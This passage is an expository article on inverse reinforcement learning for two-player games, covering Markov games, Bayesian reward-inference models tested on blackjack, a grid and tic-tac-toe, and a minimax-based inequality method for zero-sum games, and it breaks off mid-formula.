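# Inferring Rewards from Two-Player Games and Learning to Play from Expert Game Records

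## What does it mean to infer a player's reward from recorded games?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent wants from what it does. The observer assumes that the agent acts more or less sensibly and looks for a reward function (a numerical score for situations and actions) under which its behaviour makes sense. Researchers first posed the problem for a single agent whose surroundings do not plan against it, such as a pilot flying a helicopter. In a two-player game, whether a move is sensible also depends on what the other player will do. IRL for two-player games uses records of play to infer the reward of one player or both.

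Games are an attractive source of data because people have been recording them for centuries. In *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2013) suggested chess as an application, "where large libraries of expert play have been accumulated over the years". They hoped that IRL could use such libraries to imitate experts even when the experts don't play optimally. Their experiments covered only blackjack, a grid of squares and tic-tac-toe, and they left the databases to future work.

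### One agent

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is known and the task is to find good behaviour. The usual model is the Markov decision process. A state s contains everything about the present situation that affects what comes next. In chess, the state is the position, the side to move and a few facts such as castling rights. In each state the agent picks an action a, receives a reward r(s, a), and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state.

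Rewards that come later usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t. With γ = 0.9, a point scored ten steps from now is worth about 0.35 of a point scored now. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, also interprets γ as the probability that the game continues after the current move.

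Two functions sum up the future. The value function V(s) is the expected discounted reward from state s onwards when the agent follows its policy. The Q-function gives the same quantity when the agent first takes a particular action and only then follows the policy:

V(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, starting from s

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (the average of V(s′) over the possible next states s′)

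An optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q in every state, where Q assumes optimal play after that action. Ding (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that a process with finitely many states and actions has at least one deterministic optimal policy, one that never randomises.

IRL infers the reward function r from behaviour. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, defined the problem as determining the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its environment. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave algorithms for the case where the observer knows the whole policy and for the more realistic case where the observer has only a finite set of recorded trajectories.

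In both situations many rewards fit. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change the optimal policies, so even an informative reward is one of many that fit equally well. More data does not solve this, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward, an observation that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) attribute to Russell in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

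### Two players

A Markov game, or stochastic game, extends the decision process to several players. Shapley introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953), and Littman's paper brought it to reinforcement learning four decades later. In the two-player case, the agent chooses action a, the opponent chooses action o, and the next state is drawn from P(s′ | s, a, o). Each player has a reward function, which may also depend on both actions. In a zero-sum game, one function r(s, a, o) is enough, because the agent tries to maximize it and the opponent tries to minimize it. In a general-sum game, the two reward functions can be anything, so the players' interests may partly coincide.

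In the simultaneous form of the game, both players choose at once, neither seeing the other's choice. In the turn-based form, each state belongs to one player, and only that player chooses there. Chess is an alternating Markov game because it is turn-based and the players strictly alternate. *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning* (2025) treats a broader class than alternating Markov games. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* describes a Markov decision process as the special case in which one player owns every state that offers a choice.

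A best response is a policy that earns a player the most against one given policy of the opponent. If the opponent's policy never changes, finding a best response is a one-agent problem, because the transition probabilities can include the opponent's choices as well as the dice rolls. But a best response to one opponent may do very badly against another. Littman showed this with a simple version of soccer on a four-by-five grid. A policy trained by ordinary Q-learning against a randomly moving opponent won 99.4% of its games against that opponent but only 26.1% against a simple hand-written player. Littman then froze the policy and trained a challenger to beat it, and the policy won no games against the challenger. Littman also trained a policy against a copy of itself, using a variant of Q-learning that assumes the worst about the opponent. This policy won 99.3% of its games against the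 random opponent, 53.7% against the hand-written player and 37.5% against a challenger trained to beat it. Perfect worst-case play would have broken even with the challenger, so a million steps of training had not quite produced it.

An equilibrium removes the dependence on a particular opponent. It is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing only its own policy. In a zero-sum game, the agent's equilibrium policy is also a minimax policy, which secures the highest reward the agent can guarantee against any opponent.

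Shapley proved that such policies always exist in zero-sum games with finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards. *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (Attia and Oliu-Barton, 2019) states the theorem in two parts. First, every such game has a value, an amount that the agent can guarantee getting and the opponent can prevent the agent from exceeding. Second, both players can achieve this with stationary policies, which depend only on the current state.

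The other part describes how to find the values. Take any guess u(s) at the value of each state. For each state, draw up a table with a row for each of the agent's actions and a column for each of the opponent's, and enter

r(s, a, o) + γ × (the average of u(s′) over the next states s′)

Each table is now a one-shot game, which linear programming can solve. The next step is to replace u(s) with the value of that game. Repeating this process converges to the true values, which are the only ones it leaves unchanged. A stationary equilibrium also exists in general-sum games, a result that *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* credits to Fink, but it no longer comes with a worst-case guarantee.

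### A game small enough to solve by hand

Suppose two players, Row and Column, each pick the number 1 or 2 without seeing the other's choice. Column pays Row the amount in the table.

| | Column picks 1 | Column picks 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row picks 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Row picks 2 | 0 | 1 |

Row wants to match and Column wants to avoid a match. If Row always picked 1, Column would always pick 2 and Row would get nothing, so Row has to mix its choices. Let Row pick 1 with probability p. Row then expects 2p when Column picks 1, and 1 − p when Column picks 2. If Column knows p, it will choose whichever gives Row less. Row does best by making the smaller of the two as large as possible, which happens when they are equal. Setting 2p = 1 − p gives p = 1/3, and Row then expects 2/3 whatever Column does.

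Similarly, if Column picks 1 with probability q, Row expects 2q from picking 1 and 1 − q from picking 2, and Column wants to minimize the larger of these. The minimum is where the two are equal, again at q = 1/3, and Row then gets 2/3. Each side therefore picks 1 a third of the time, and the value of the game is 2/3. A formula that Attia and Oliu-Barton quote gives the same value. It divides the determinant of a suitable square block of the table by the sum of the block's cofactors. Here the block is the whole table, so the result is 2/(1 + 0 + 0 + 2) = 2/3.

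If the players repeat the game forever with γ = 0.9, there is still only one state, and Shapley's condition is v = 2/3 + 0.9v. So v = 20/3, and the players still mix in a 1:2 ratio in every round.

In this solution, Row picks 1, which can bring a reward of 2, only half as often as 2, which can bring a reward of 1. An observer who ignored Column and read Row's frequencies as preferences would wrongly conclude that picking 2 can bring the higher reward. Row's low frequency of 1 makes sense only given Column's wish to avoid the larger loss.

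If the players take turns, neither needs to randomise. If Row picks first and Column sees the pick, Column avoids the match and Row gets 0. If Column picks first, it picks 2, Row matches, and Row gets 1. Littman points out that in any turn-taking game, some deterministic policy does at least as well as the best random one. The need to randomise comes from not knowing the opponent's current move, and in chess a player always knows it.

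### Players who make mistakes, and copies of players

Real players do not always find the best move, and a model that assumed they did would break at the first blunder. A common remedy is the softmax policy, which Tossou and Dimitrakakis also use:

π(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / (the sum of exp(β × Q(s, b)) over all available actions b)

A softmax player can pick any action but is more likely to pick better ones. The inverse temperature β measures how reliably the player picks the better action. At β = 0 the player picks uniformly at random, and as β grows the player gets closer to always picking the best action. If Column picks 1 half the time, Row's Q-values are 1 for picking 1 and 1/2 for picking 2. Row then picks 1 about 62% of the time with β = 1 and about 92% with β = 5.

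This turns IRL into a statistical problem. Any candidate reward implies Q-values, and the Q-values imply a probability for every recorded move, so the observer can look for the reward that makes the whole record most probable. In a game, computing Q-values from a reward also requires an assumption about the opponent. The observer might treat the opponent as a fixed part of the environment or assume that both players are at or near an equilibrium, and can infer different rewards from the same moves depending on that choice.

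Behaviour cloning learns a policy by supervised learning, without inferring a reward. From recorded pairs of state and action, a program learns to predict the action from the state, typically by maximising the probability it assigns to the recorded actions. In the number game, this only requires counting: if Row picked 1 in 100 of 300 recorded rounds, the clone picks 1 with probability 1/3. In chess, most positions beyond the opening never come up twice, so a neural network or some other model has to generalise from similar positions. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides the field of learning from demonstrations into copying behaviour directly and recovering its hidden objective. Its examples of copying include AlphaGo, the program that beat a human Go master, whose developers first trained its network on human games.

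The extra work of IRL is supposed to help when something about the game changes. Suppose Column now picks first and Row can see the choice. The clone of Row still picks 1 a third of the time, so its expected reward is 2/3 whichever number Column chose. A player who knows Row's rewards can solve the new game, match Column's number every time and collect at least 1.

### What a game database holds

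Chess records are plentiful. The free playing site Lichess publishes every rated game its users have played, more than 7 billion in standard chess. Commercial collections are far smaller and concentrate on stronger players. ChessBase's Mega Database 2026 holds over 11.7 million games, the earliest from 1475. *Chessgames Statistics* reports that chessgames.com has about 1.9 million games, averaging 40.6 moves. White won 37.6% of them, Black won 28.3%, and the rest were draws. Elo ratings estimate a player's strength from results, and the rated players in this collection average 2164, well above an ordinary club player.

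A typical chess record lists the moves in order, the result, the opening, the time control and often both players' ratings. Baselight's *Chess Game Dataset (Lichess)*, a sample of about 20,000 games, has all of these fields and the players' identities. Records don't need to store positions, because a program can reconstruct them from the moves. A record that includes the result gives more information than the IRL problem usually assumes. Tossou and Dimitrakakis, for example, define a demonstration as a sequence of states and actions without rewards.

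Most game records don't include the players' reasons for their moves. A record of only the moves and result doesn't show whether a player offered a draw out of caution or because they had to catch a train. ChessBase counts a little over 114,000 annotated games in its collection, about 1%, and on chessgames.com the share is 0.12%. Even good annotations are often written after the game, sometimes by someone other than the player.

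Game records also omit the probabilities with which players choose their moves. A record shows that a player chose 1, but not that the player had a one-third chance of choosing it. Thirty rounds of the number game would give only a rough estimate of the probabilities, because a player with that one-third chance could easily pick 1 anywhere from 5 to 15 times. A chess position that occurs once gives just one move. Pooling the games of many players gives more moves per position, but the combined probabilities may not match how any one of them plays.

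Game records also don't show what would have happened after moves that nobody tried. In chess, unlike in most domains, we can use the rules to work out exactly which position an untried move would have produced. But we can't work out how this particular opponent would have replied, and the move's Q-value depends on that reply. Strong players avoid bad moves, so a library of expert games has few examples of opponents punishing such moves.

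### Explaining, predicting and playing well

People who learn from game records may have different goals. They may want to explain the play by finding the objectives behind the moves. They may want to predict what a particular player, or players of a given strength, would do in a given position. Or they may want a program that plays well.

Suppose that in the records of the number game, Row picks 1 a third of the time and Column picks 1 half the time. Explaining Row's play means recovering something like the table of payments, up to whatever ambiguity remains. Predicting it requires only the number 1/3 and no knowledge of the payments. Someone who knows the payments can play well as Row without explaining or predicting the recorded Row's play. The best response to this Column is to pick 1 every time, which averages 1 a round, compared with 2/3 for the recorded Row. This policy is risky because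 a Column who notices it will switch to 2 and pay nothing. The equilibrium mixture averages only 2/3 a round, but it guarantees that average whatever Column does.

So "playing well" can mean beating the opponents at hand or being hard for any opponent to beat. A standard measure of the second is the Nash gap, the most that either player could gain by changing policy while the other player's policy stays fixed. If Row picks 1 half the time and Column picks 1 a third of the time, Row still makes 2/3 on average and can't do better, but Column could cut the average payment to 1/2 by always picking 2. The gap is therefore 1/6, whereas at the equilibrium it is zero.

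A method can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. A program that predicted a beginner's every move would play like a beginner. A program that never lost could be bad at predicting what people do, and a reward can fit all the moves without explaining any of them, as a reward of zero does. Tossou and Dimitrakakis estimated the demonstrator's preferences in order to build a better policy for the same task, so they scored their algorithms on how far the resulting policy fell short of the best possible value, not on how closely the inferred reward resembled the true one.

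## Can the opponent be treated as part of the environment?

If the opponent's policy never changes, the answer is yes. Write π₂(o | s) for the probability that the opponent chooses o in state s. Averaging over the opponent's choices gives new transition probabilities and a new reward:

P̄(s′ | s, a) = the sum over o of π₂(o | s) × P(s′ | s, a, o)

r̄(s, a) = the sum over o of π₂(o | s) × r(s, a, o)

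P̄ and r̄ depend only on the state and the agent's own action, so they define an ordinary Markov decision process. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) states that this reduction is exact for any number of opponents with stationary policies. The optimal policies of the reduced process are the best responses to those opponents.

In the number game, which has only one state, the averaging affects only the reward. If Column picks 1 half the time, r̄(1) = 1 and r̄(2) = ½. In a turn-based game, the averaging affects the transitions. Suppose X has just moved in tic-tac-toe, six squares are empty, and O plays at random. X's move then leads to one of six boards, each with probability 1/6, and X chooses again from there.

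An observer can use this reduction without knowing π₂. Each pair of successive positions with X to move is a sample from P̄, because the change between them includes O's reply. So a record of games against an unknown opponent is the same kind of data as a record of one agent acting in an unknown environment.

However, the values in the reduced problem apply only to this opponent. In an example of Garrido-Merchán's, play alternates between two states whatever the players do, with γ = 0.9. In one state they play matching pennies for a stake of 1. In the other, the row player receives 0 or 3 from the first action and 2 or −1 from the second, depending on the column player's choice. The value of this zero-sum game, starting from matching pennies, is about 4.74. If the row player picks the first action 80% of the time in both states and the column player picks it 25% of the time, the row player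 gets 6.71. The best response to that column player gets about 13.29, but it is deterministic, and a column player who knows the policy can hold the row player to −5.26.

### From reward weights to Q weights

Tossou and Dimitrakakis built two algorithms on this idea by adapting Bayesian models for known environments. The reward-prior model adapts the one in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011), which starts from a prior on rewards and derives the demonstrator's policy from the reward. The policy-optimality model adapts the one in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011), which introduced a prior on how close to optimal the demonstrator's policy is.

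The reward-prior model describes each state and action by a list of numbers, its features. In tic-tac-toe, one feature might count the lines that contain two Xs and an empty square. The reward is a weighted sum of reward features, and Q is a weighted sum of another set of features:

r(s, a) = g_R(s, a) · w_R

Q(s, a) = g_Q(s, a) · w_Q

The weights w_R and w_Q are unknown, but once w_R is chosen, w_Q is no longer free. If the demonstrator took action a_t in state s_t and then a_{t+1} in s_{t+1}, the Q-values should satisfy

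Q(s_t, a_t) ≈ r(s_t, a_t) + γQ(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})

This holds on average and not at every step, because the opponent could have replied differently. To find weights that satisfy it as well as possible, the model uses LSTDQ, a least-squares method for estimating the Q-function of a fixed policy from samples. Lagoudakis and Parr (2003), in *Least-Squares Policy Iteration*, developed it for ordinary reinforcement learning. LSTDQ chooses w_Q so that the errors cancel out when we multiply them by any of the features and add them up over the record:

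the sum over t of g_Q(s_t, a_t) × [Q(s_t, a_t) − γQ(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) − r(s_t, a_t)] = 0

This is one linear equation per Q feature, so the size of the system depends on the number of features and not on the number of states. Lagoudakis and Parr assume that the samples include the rewards. In IRL they don't, but since the reward is linear in w_R, the unknown weights can come outside the sum. The equations become A w_Q = Z w_R, where

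A = the sum over t of g_Q(s_t, a_t) [g_Q(s_t, a_t) − γ g_Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})]ᵀ

Z = the sum over t of g_Q(s_t, a_t) g_R(s_t, a_t)ᵀ

So w_Q = C w_R, with C = A⁻¹Z. A and Z contain only recorded states and actions, so a program can compute C once and then turn any candidate reward into Q-values with a matrix multiplication. It doesn't need to simulate the game or model the opponent.

The last step is to find the reward that makes the recorded moves most probable, assuming that the demonstrator follows a softmax policy. The program maximises

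the sum over t of [βQ(s_t, a_t) − ln(the sum over available actions a′ of exp(βQ(s_t, a′)))]

with Q(s, a) = g_Q(s, a) · C w_R. This function is concave in w_R, so it has no lower peaks where a search could get stuck. Tossou and Dimitrakakis use flat priors, which means that only the likelihood matters. They can then set β to any positive number, because doubling β and halving all the weights changes nothing. They also tried priors that favour sparse rewards, but these made the optimisation harder and didn't improve the results.

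The repeated number game is small enough to follow the whole procedure. Suppose Row picks 1 in a third of the rounds, independently each time, and the model has one feature for each pick. With a long record and γ = 0.9, LSTDQ gives

Q(a) = r(a) + 9 × [r(1)/3 + 2r(2)/3]

The second term is the future reward, which is the same for both picks and so doesn't affect the softmax probabilities. To match the record, Row must be twice as likely to pick 2 as 1, so r(2) − r(1) = ln 2 / β, or about 0.69 with β = 1. Under this model, picking 2 is therefore better for Row.

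That conclusion is wrong if both players are at the equilibrium, where Row's two actions are equally good. The reduction is still valid, because Column's policy is fixed. The error comes from the softmax assumption, under which a player with two equally good actions picks each half the time. Tossou and Dimitrakakis avoid this problem by considering alternating games, in which players don't need to randomise.

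LSTDQ estimates the reward that follows an action if the demonstrator then continues as usual, which may be less than the reward under best play. Tossou and Dimitrakakis write the result as an optimal Q-function, but the matrix A contains the demonstrator's actual next actions.

LSTDQ also fits best where it has the most samples. Lagoudakis and Parr taught a program to balance and ride a simulated bicycle from trials with randomly chosen actions, so their samples included plenty of bad choices. Experts rarely make bad choices, and the estimated Q-value of a move the expert never made depends entirely on the features it shares with recorded moves.

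### A regression on moves

The policy-optimality model leaves out the reward. In the original version by Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, each policy has a set of rewards under which it is within ε of optimal, and smaller values of ε are more probable. Searching that set is hard unless the candidate rewards form a finite list. If the environment is unknown, the search must also cover possible environments. Tossou and Dimitrakakis instead write Q(s, a) = g_Q(s, a) · w_Q and maximise the same likelihood directly over w_Q, without the matrix C.

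This is a logistic regression on moves. Each recorded decision is a training example, and the available moves are the possible answers. The model gives each move a score, and fitting raises the scores of the moves the demonstrator chose relative to the alternatives. The method is therefore behaviour cloning with a linear scoring rule. Tossou and Dimitrakakis describe a variant with a sparse prior as a kind of classifier.

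The regression doesn't use what happened after a move, so we could split the games into single positions, shuffle them and get the same weights. The discount factor has no effect on the weights either. The reward-prior model depends on the order of the positions, because A compares each position with the next.

The fitted scores have the form of a value function, but the record determines them only up to an arbitrary amount added to every action's score in a given state. With β = 1, Q-values of 101 and 100.5 give the same 62% chance of choosing the better action as Q-values of 1 and 0.5. The blackjack experiment uses 14 features for each of two actions, so it has 28 weights. Adding the same 14 numbers to both actions' weights leaves every probability unchanged, so the data can determine at most the 14 differences between them.

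These arbitrary amounts matter when we try to get back to a reward. Rearranging the definition of Q gives

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (the average of V(s′) over the possible next states s′)

If we raise all the Q-values in one state by 100, we have to lower the rewards of the actions that lead there to compensate. We can't tell from the moves whether we should have raised them. To use the formula, we also need to know which states tend to follow each action, and the regression doesn't use that information.

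*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives an extreme example, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of its probability under the demonstrator's policy. A chess player who opens with the king's pawn half the time would get a reward of ln 0.5, about −0.69, for that move. Under the softmax model with β = 1, the value of a state is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over the actions. If future values are zero, exp(Q) is just the probability of the action. These probabilities sum to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so every state does have a value of zero. This reward reproduces the policy exactly, and a player who had it would never need to look ahead. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses the same log-policy reward as a convenient representative of all the rewards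 that fit.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* picks out one reward by supplementing the regression with transition data and a condition that fixes the average reward in each state. Without that condition, the log-policy reward is still enough to compare two policies, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. A new opponent changes the transition probabilities, which is one reason a reward inferred against one opponent may fail against another.

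The reward-prior model is more constrained because its Q-values must follow from some reward under the recorded transitions, which ties them to what happened next in the games. In blackjack, it fits 14 reward weights instead of 28 Q weights. More than one reward may still be possible under this restriction.

### Blackjack and a grid

Tossou and Dimitrakakis tested both models in three domains and compared them with earlier IRL methods, all of which were given a model of how the environment behaved. They measured a learned policy's loss as the difference between the best possible value and the policy's value, averaged over starting states.

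The dealer in blackjack is a kind of opponent who always takes cards until reaching 17 and then stops. The dealer can therefore be treated as part of the environment without any approximation. A state consists of the player's total from 12 to 21, the dealer's visible card and whether the player has an ace that can count as 11. That makes 200 states, plus one for the end of the game. The demonstrator played optimally, and the number of recorded games ranged from 10 to 10,000. The results are averages over 200 runs.

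With enough games, the two new models reached the demonstrator's level, and they needed much less computing time than any of the other methods. The reward-prior model did better than the best earlier method, FIRL, which builds its own reward features by logically combining simpler ones. Three of the other methods, including the fully Bayesian version of the reward-prior model, were still far from good play after 10,000 games.

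The second test had no opponent. An agent moved around a grid of 32 × 32 squares, with positive rewards in regions at two opposite corners and negative rewards elsewhere. Each move had a 0.3 probability of failing, which sent the agent in a random direction. The demonstrator was again optimal, and each demonstration lasted eight steps. Both new models and FIRL improved with more data. The policy-optimality model did slightly better than all the others with little data, and both new models performed similarly to FIRL with a lot.

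Good results in these two domains don't require a good estimate of the reward. The demonstrator was optimal, so a perfect copy would have had a loss of zero, and the policy-optimality model works by copying. The earlier methods had to find a reward and then compute a policy from it, which is harder, and a small mistake in the reward can change many decisions. Tossou and Dimitrakakis suggest that their method also has an advantage over others that use linear rewards because its concave likelihood guarantees finding the best fit.

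### Beating the demonstrator at tic-tac-toe

In tic-tac-toe, the demonstrator had room for improvement. It played X against an O player that chose uniformly at random among the empty squares. X always made a minimax-optimal move, picking at random when there were several. The features included counts of lines with one, two or three marks of the same kind, and the Q features described the board after X's move and before O's reply. The experiment again used 10 to 10,000 demonstrations and 200 runs.

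Tossou and Dimitrakakis then tested the learned policies against an optimal O and the random O. Against the optimal O, both models soon matched minimax play, as did maximum-entropy IRL, an earlier method. Against the random O, both models did better than the demonstrator they had learned from, while maximum-entropy IRL only equalled it. FIRL, which had done so well in the other domains, failed completely against both opponents.

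A player can get better results than a minimax player in this way because minimax play isn't a best response to a random opponent. Perfect play leads to a draw from any of X's nine opening moves, so a minimax X may open anywhere. Later in the game, it treats all moves that keep the draw as equal, even if some give a random opponent many more chances to go wrong.

The solution to Jane Street's puzzle *Tic Tac Oh* (2015) gives the best possible result. X should start in a corner. If O doesn't take the centre, X can force a win. O takes the centre with probability 1/8, and then has to make two blocking moves, with probabilities 1/6 and 1/4, to draw. So X wins with probability 1 − 1/192 = 191/192 and never loses.

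The puzzle shows that a policy can beat the demonstrator's results without taking any risk, although Tossou and Dimitrakakis write that their learned policies take "a little risk" to do so. X's strategy in the puzzle is safe against any opponent, so all of its moves are minimax-optimal, and the demonstrator could have chosen every one of them just by breaking ties better.

Tossou and Dimitrakakis think the models learned to do this because they allow for a suboptimal demonstrator. In their view, maximum-entropy IRL searches for a reward that makes the demonstrator optimal and so ends up imitating it, while the new models infer the demonstrator's true reward and then optimize it more effectively than the demonstrator did.

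I don't think

 this account is enough. Maximum-entropy IRL also allows for mistakes: as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* describes it, the demonstrator follows a softmax policy there too. And the policy-optimality model never estimates a reward, so it can't have found the true one and pursued it.

Another possible explanation is that the models learned from games against the same random opponent they later faced. In the reward-prior model, the matrix A contains the positions that followed O's random replies. If the fitted reward is higher for completed lines of Xs, then Q reflects how often the demonstrator went on to win against this particular O. The demonstrator opened on all nine squares, so if corner openings led to more wins, the corners get higher Q-values. Lagoudakis and Parr recall the standard result that always choosing the action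 with the highest Q-value under some policy gives a new policy at least as good as the old one. A player who did this with the demonstrator's Q-values would break ties in favour of moves that work well against a random O.

The result holds only for exact Q-values, and the improvement is in the inferred reward, which may differ from the true one. The guarantees are much weaker with approximate Q-values. Lagoudakis and Parr quote a bound for repeated improvement steps that allows a final shortfall of up to 2γ/(1 − γ)² times the error in Q, which is 180 times the error when γ = 0.9.

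Some independent evidence suggests that playing a random opponent is enough to produce this pattern. In Probably wrong's blog post *Computers learning Tic-Tac-Toe using tables* (2025), a simulated program learned by Q-learning against a random player, without a demonstrator. Moving second, it won close to 90% of its games against the random player, compared with 80% for a minimax player, and it still drew every game against minimax. But this program received the true rewards and could try out its own moves, so it had more information than a record of someone else's games provides.

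This explanation can't apply to the policy-optimality model, which ignores O's replies. The random opponent affects that model only through the positions in the record. A random O blunders often, so the record includes many positions where X can force a win, and in those positions the demonstrator chooses only winning moves. The regression may learn to give high scores to features typical of those moves, such as two simultaneous threats. In drawn positions, the same scores would then favour moves that create threats, which a random O usually fails to block. This account is a conjecture, but it doesn't assume a true reward or a model of the opponent.

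One could separate these explanations by recording the same demonstrator against an optimal O, fitting the models to those games, and having the fitted models play a random O. The improvement should persist if it comes from allowing for a suboptimal demonstrator, but mostly disappear if it comes from the random opponent's games. Tossou and Dimitrakakis recorded games only against the random O, so their results can't distinguish between the two.

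### Opponents who remember, vary or adapt

The reduction requires the opponent's move probabilities to depend only on the current state. An opponent who follows a fixed rule can still violate this. For example, if Column always picks the number Row didn't pick in the previous round, its next pick depends on the past. Including Row's previous pick in the state fixes this. Garrido-Merchán notes that the same approach works for any opponent with a finite memory, provided that the agent can see what is in it. If the memory is hidden, the agent faces a partially observable problem and has to guess what it contains from the opponent's moves.

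Such problems can be extremely hard. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) considers a learner who plays K games of H steps each against an opponent with a fixed, unknown policy that may depend on the history of the game. The learner tries to match the best policy that depends only on the current state. In the worst case, its total shortfall grows in proportion to the smaller of K and 2^H. For games of 40 steps, the learner might therefore need about a trillion games before its average shortfall per game began to shrink. The proof uses an artificial game in which the opponent's memory acts as a hidden state, and ordinary opponents may be far easier to learn about.

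Pooling games against many opponents causes the same difficulty, even if each opponent has a stationary policy. Suppose half of all Columns always pick 1 and the other half always pick 2. On average they pick 1 half the time, but no individual Column does, and after one round Row knows which kind it is facing. An observer who used the average could not explain why Row then switches to the right number. With chess records, an observer can include the opponent's name or rating in the state, but most pairs of players have played too few games to estimate a separate policy.

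An opponent may also change over time. If a single Column picks 1 for a hundred rounds and then 2 for a hundred rounds, and Row matches it every time, Row has played perfectly. But over the whole record, both players picked each number half the time, so a one-state model fitted to Row's picks implies that the two numbers are equally good for Row. Column's average play is also a poor guide to future play, because the best response to it is to pick 1 every time, which would earn nothing now that Column picks 2.

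Garrido-Merchán points out that this happens whenever several agents learn at the same time. Each agent's transition probabilities and rewards keep changing as the others learn, so the usual convergence guarantee for Q-learning no longer applies. Even an opponent who was stationary throughout the record may start to adapt when facing a new player. The learned policy can then provoke replies that appear nowhere in the data, and it may lose what it gained by exploiting the opponent's old habits. To predict those replies, an observer needs some account of what the opponent wants. Researchers have compared one-agent and two-agent inference on a small soccer game to measure how much such an account helps.

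## How is the reward inferred when both players are assumed to play optimally?

If both players of a zero-sum game follow minimax policies, each policy is evidence about the same reward function, because one player's gain is the other's loss. A move that the opponent avoids can then reveal something about what the agent wants. Lin, Beling and Cogill (2018) built a Bayesian method on this idea in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Two-Person Zero-Sum Games*. They had presented the model at a conference in 2013, and the results of the first soccer study below come from a longer version circulated in 2014. The journal version still works only for zero-sum games, as Lin, Adams and Beling (2018) note in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-sum Stochastic Games*.

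In this method, the observer knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and both players' complete policies in every state, but not the reward r(s, a, o).

### From minimax play to linear inequalities

Take one state s and draw up the table of Q-values, with a row for each of the agent's actions and a column for each of the opponent's. Let V(s) be the average of this table when both players choose according to their policies π₁ and π₂. The policies are minimax if, in every state,

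the sum over o of π₂(o | s) × Q(s, a, o) ≤ V(s), for every action a of the agent

the sum over a of π₁(a | s) × Q(s, a, o) ≥ V(s), for every action o of the opponent

The first line means that the agent can't gain by switching to any single action, and the second that the opponent can't lower the agent's value by doing so. We don't need to check mixtures separately, because a mixture can't do better than its best action. Any action that a player uses with positive probability must give exactly V(s). If one of them gave less, another would have to give more to keep the average at V(s), which would violate the inequalities.

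These conditions are about Q, and the observer wants r. The link is simple because the policies are known and stay fixed. Stack all the rewards r(s, a, o) into one long column r. Let B be the matrix that averages over both players' choices, so that Br lists the expected immediate reward in each state. Let P contain the transition probabilities for every state and pair of actions, and let G contain the probabilities of moving from state to state when both players follow their policies. Then

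V = Br + γGV, so V = (I − γG)⁻¹Br

Q = r + γPV = Dr, where D = I + γP(I − γG)⁻¹B

Here I is the identity matrix, and the inverse exists because γ is less than 1. Both V and Q are linear in r, so adding two reward functions also adds their Q-values. This wouldn't generally be true if the players changed their policies whenever the reward changed.

Now replace Q by Dr in the minimax conditions. Write B_a for the version of B in which the agent always takes action a and the opponent keeps to π₂, and B_o for the version in which the opponent always takes o and the agent keeps to π₁. The conditions become

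(B_a − B)Dr ≤ 0 for every a

(B_o − B)Dr ≥ 0 for every o

Everything except r is a known number, so these are ordinary linear inequalities, one for each action of each player in each state.

The conditions are shorter if the reward depends only on the state. The agent collects the current state's reward whatever it does, so only the next state matters, and the agent's condition is (G − G_a)(I − γG)⁻¹r ≥ 0. The opponent's condition replaces G_a with G_o and reverses the inequality. G_a and G_o modify G in the same way that B_a and B_o modify B.

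### The number game in reverse

The repeated number game shows what the inequalities can pin down. Row and Column each pick 1 a third of the time, and the observer wants to recover the four payments. Write r₁₂ for what Row gets when Row picks 1 and Column picks 2, and so on. There is only one state, so the future is the same after every round and drops out. Both players use both actions, which turns all the inequalities into equations:

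r₁₁ + 2r₁₂ = r₂₁ + 2r₂₂ (Row's two picks are equally good)

r₁₁ + 2r₂₁ = r₁₂ + 2r₂₂ (Column's two picks are equally good)

Subtracting one equation from the other gives r₁₂ = r₂₁. If c is this common payment, the other two payments are r₂₂ = c + d and r₁₁ = c + 2d for some number d. The true table has c = 0 and d = 1.

So the observer learns that the two mismatches give the same reward, and that the reward for a match on 1 differs from it by twice as much as the reward for a match on 2 does. Fitting the one-agent softmax model to the same frequencies gave the incorrect result that picking 2 was better for Row.

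But d can be any number. With d = 0, every outcome gives the same reward, so neither player has a reason to prefer any choice. With d = −1, Row loses 2 or 1 for a match, so Row now wants to avoid matches and Column wants them, yet in equilibrium both still pick 1 a third of the time. An observer who knows both policies perfectly therefore still can't tell which player is trying to match.

### Choosing one reward with a prior

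As in the one-agent problem, a reward of zero everywhere satisfies every inequality, and any reward that fits still fits when multiplied by a positive number. Choosing one reward therefore requires a criterion beyond the observed play.

In the Bayesian method this is a Gaussian prior on r, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The mean is the observer's best guess before seeing any play. The covariance matrix expresses how unsure the observer is about each reward and which rewards ought to rise and fall together. The likelihood is all or nothing: 1 if the observed policies are minimax under r, and 0 if they aren't. The posterior is therefore the prior with every reward that breaks an inequality cut away, and the most probable reward is the solution of

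minimise ½(r − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(r − μ), subject to the inequalities

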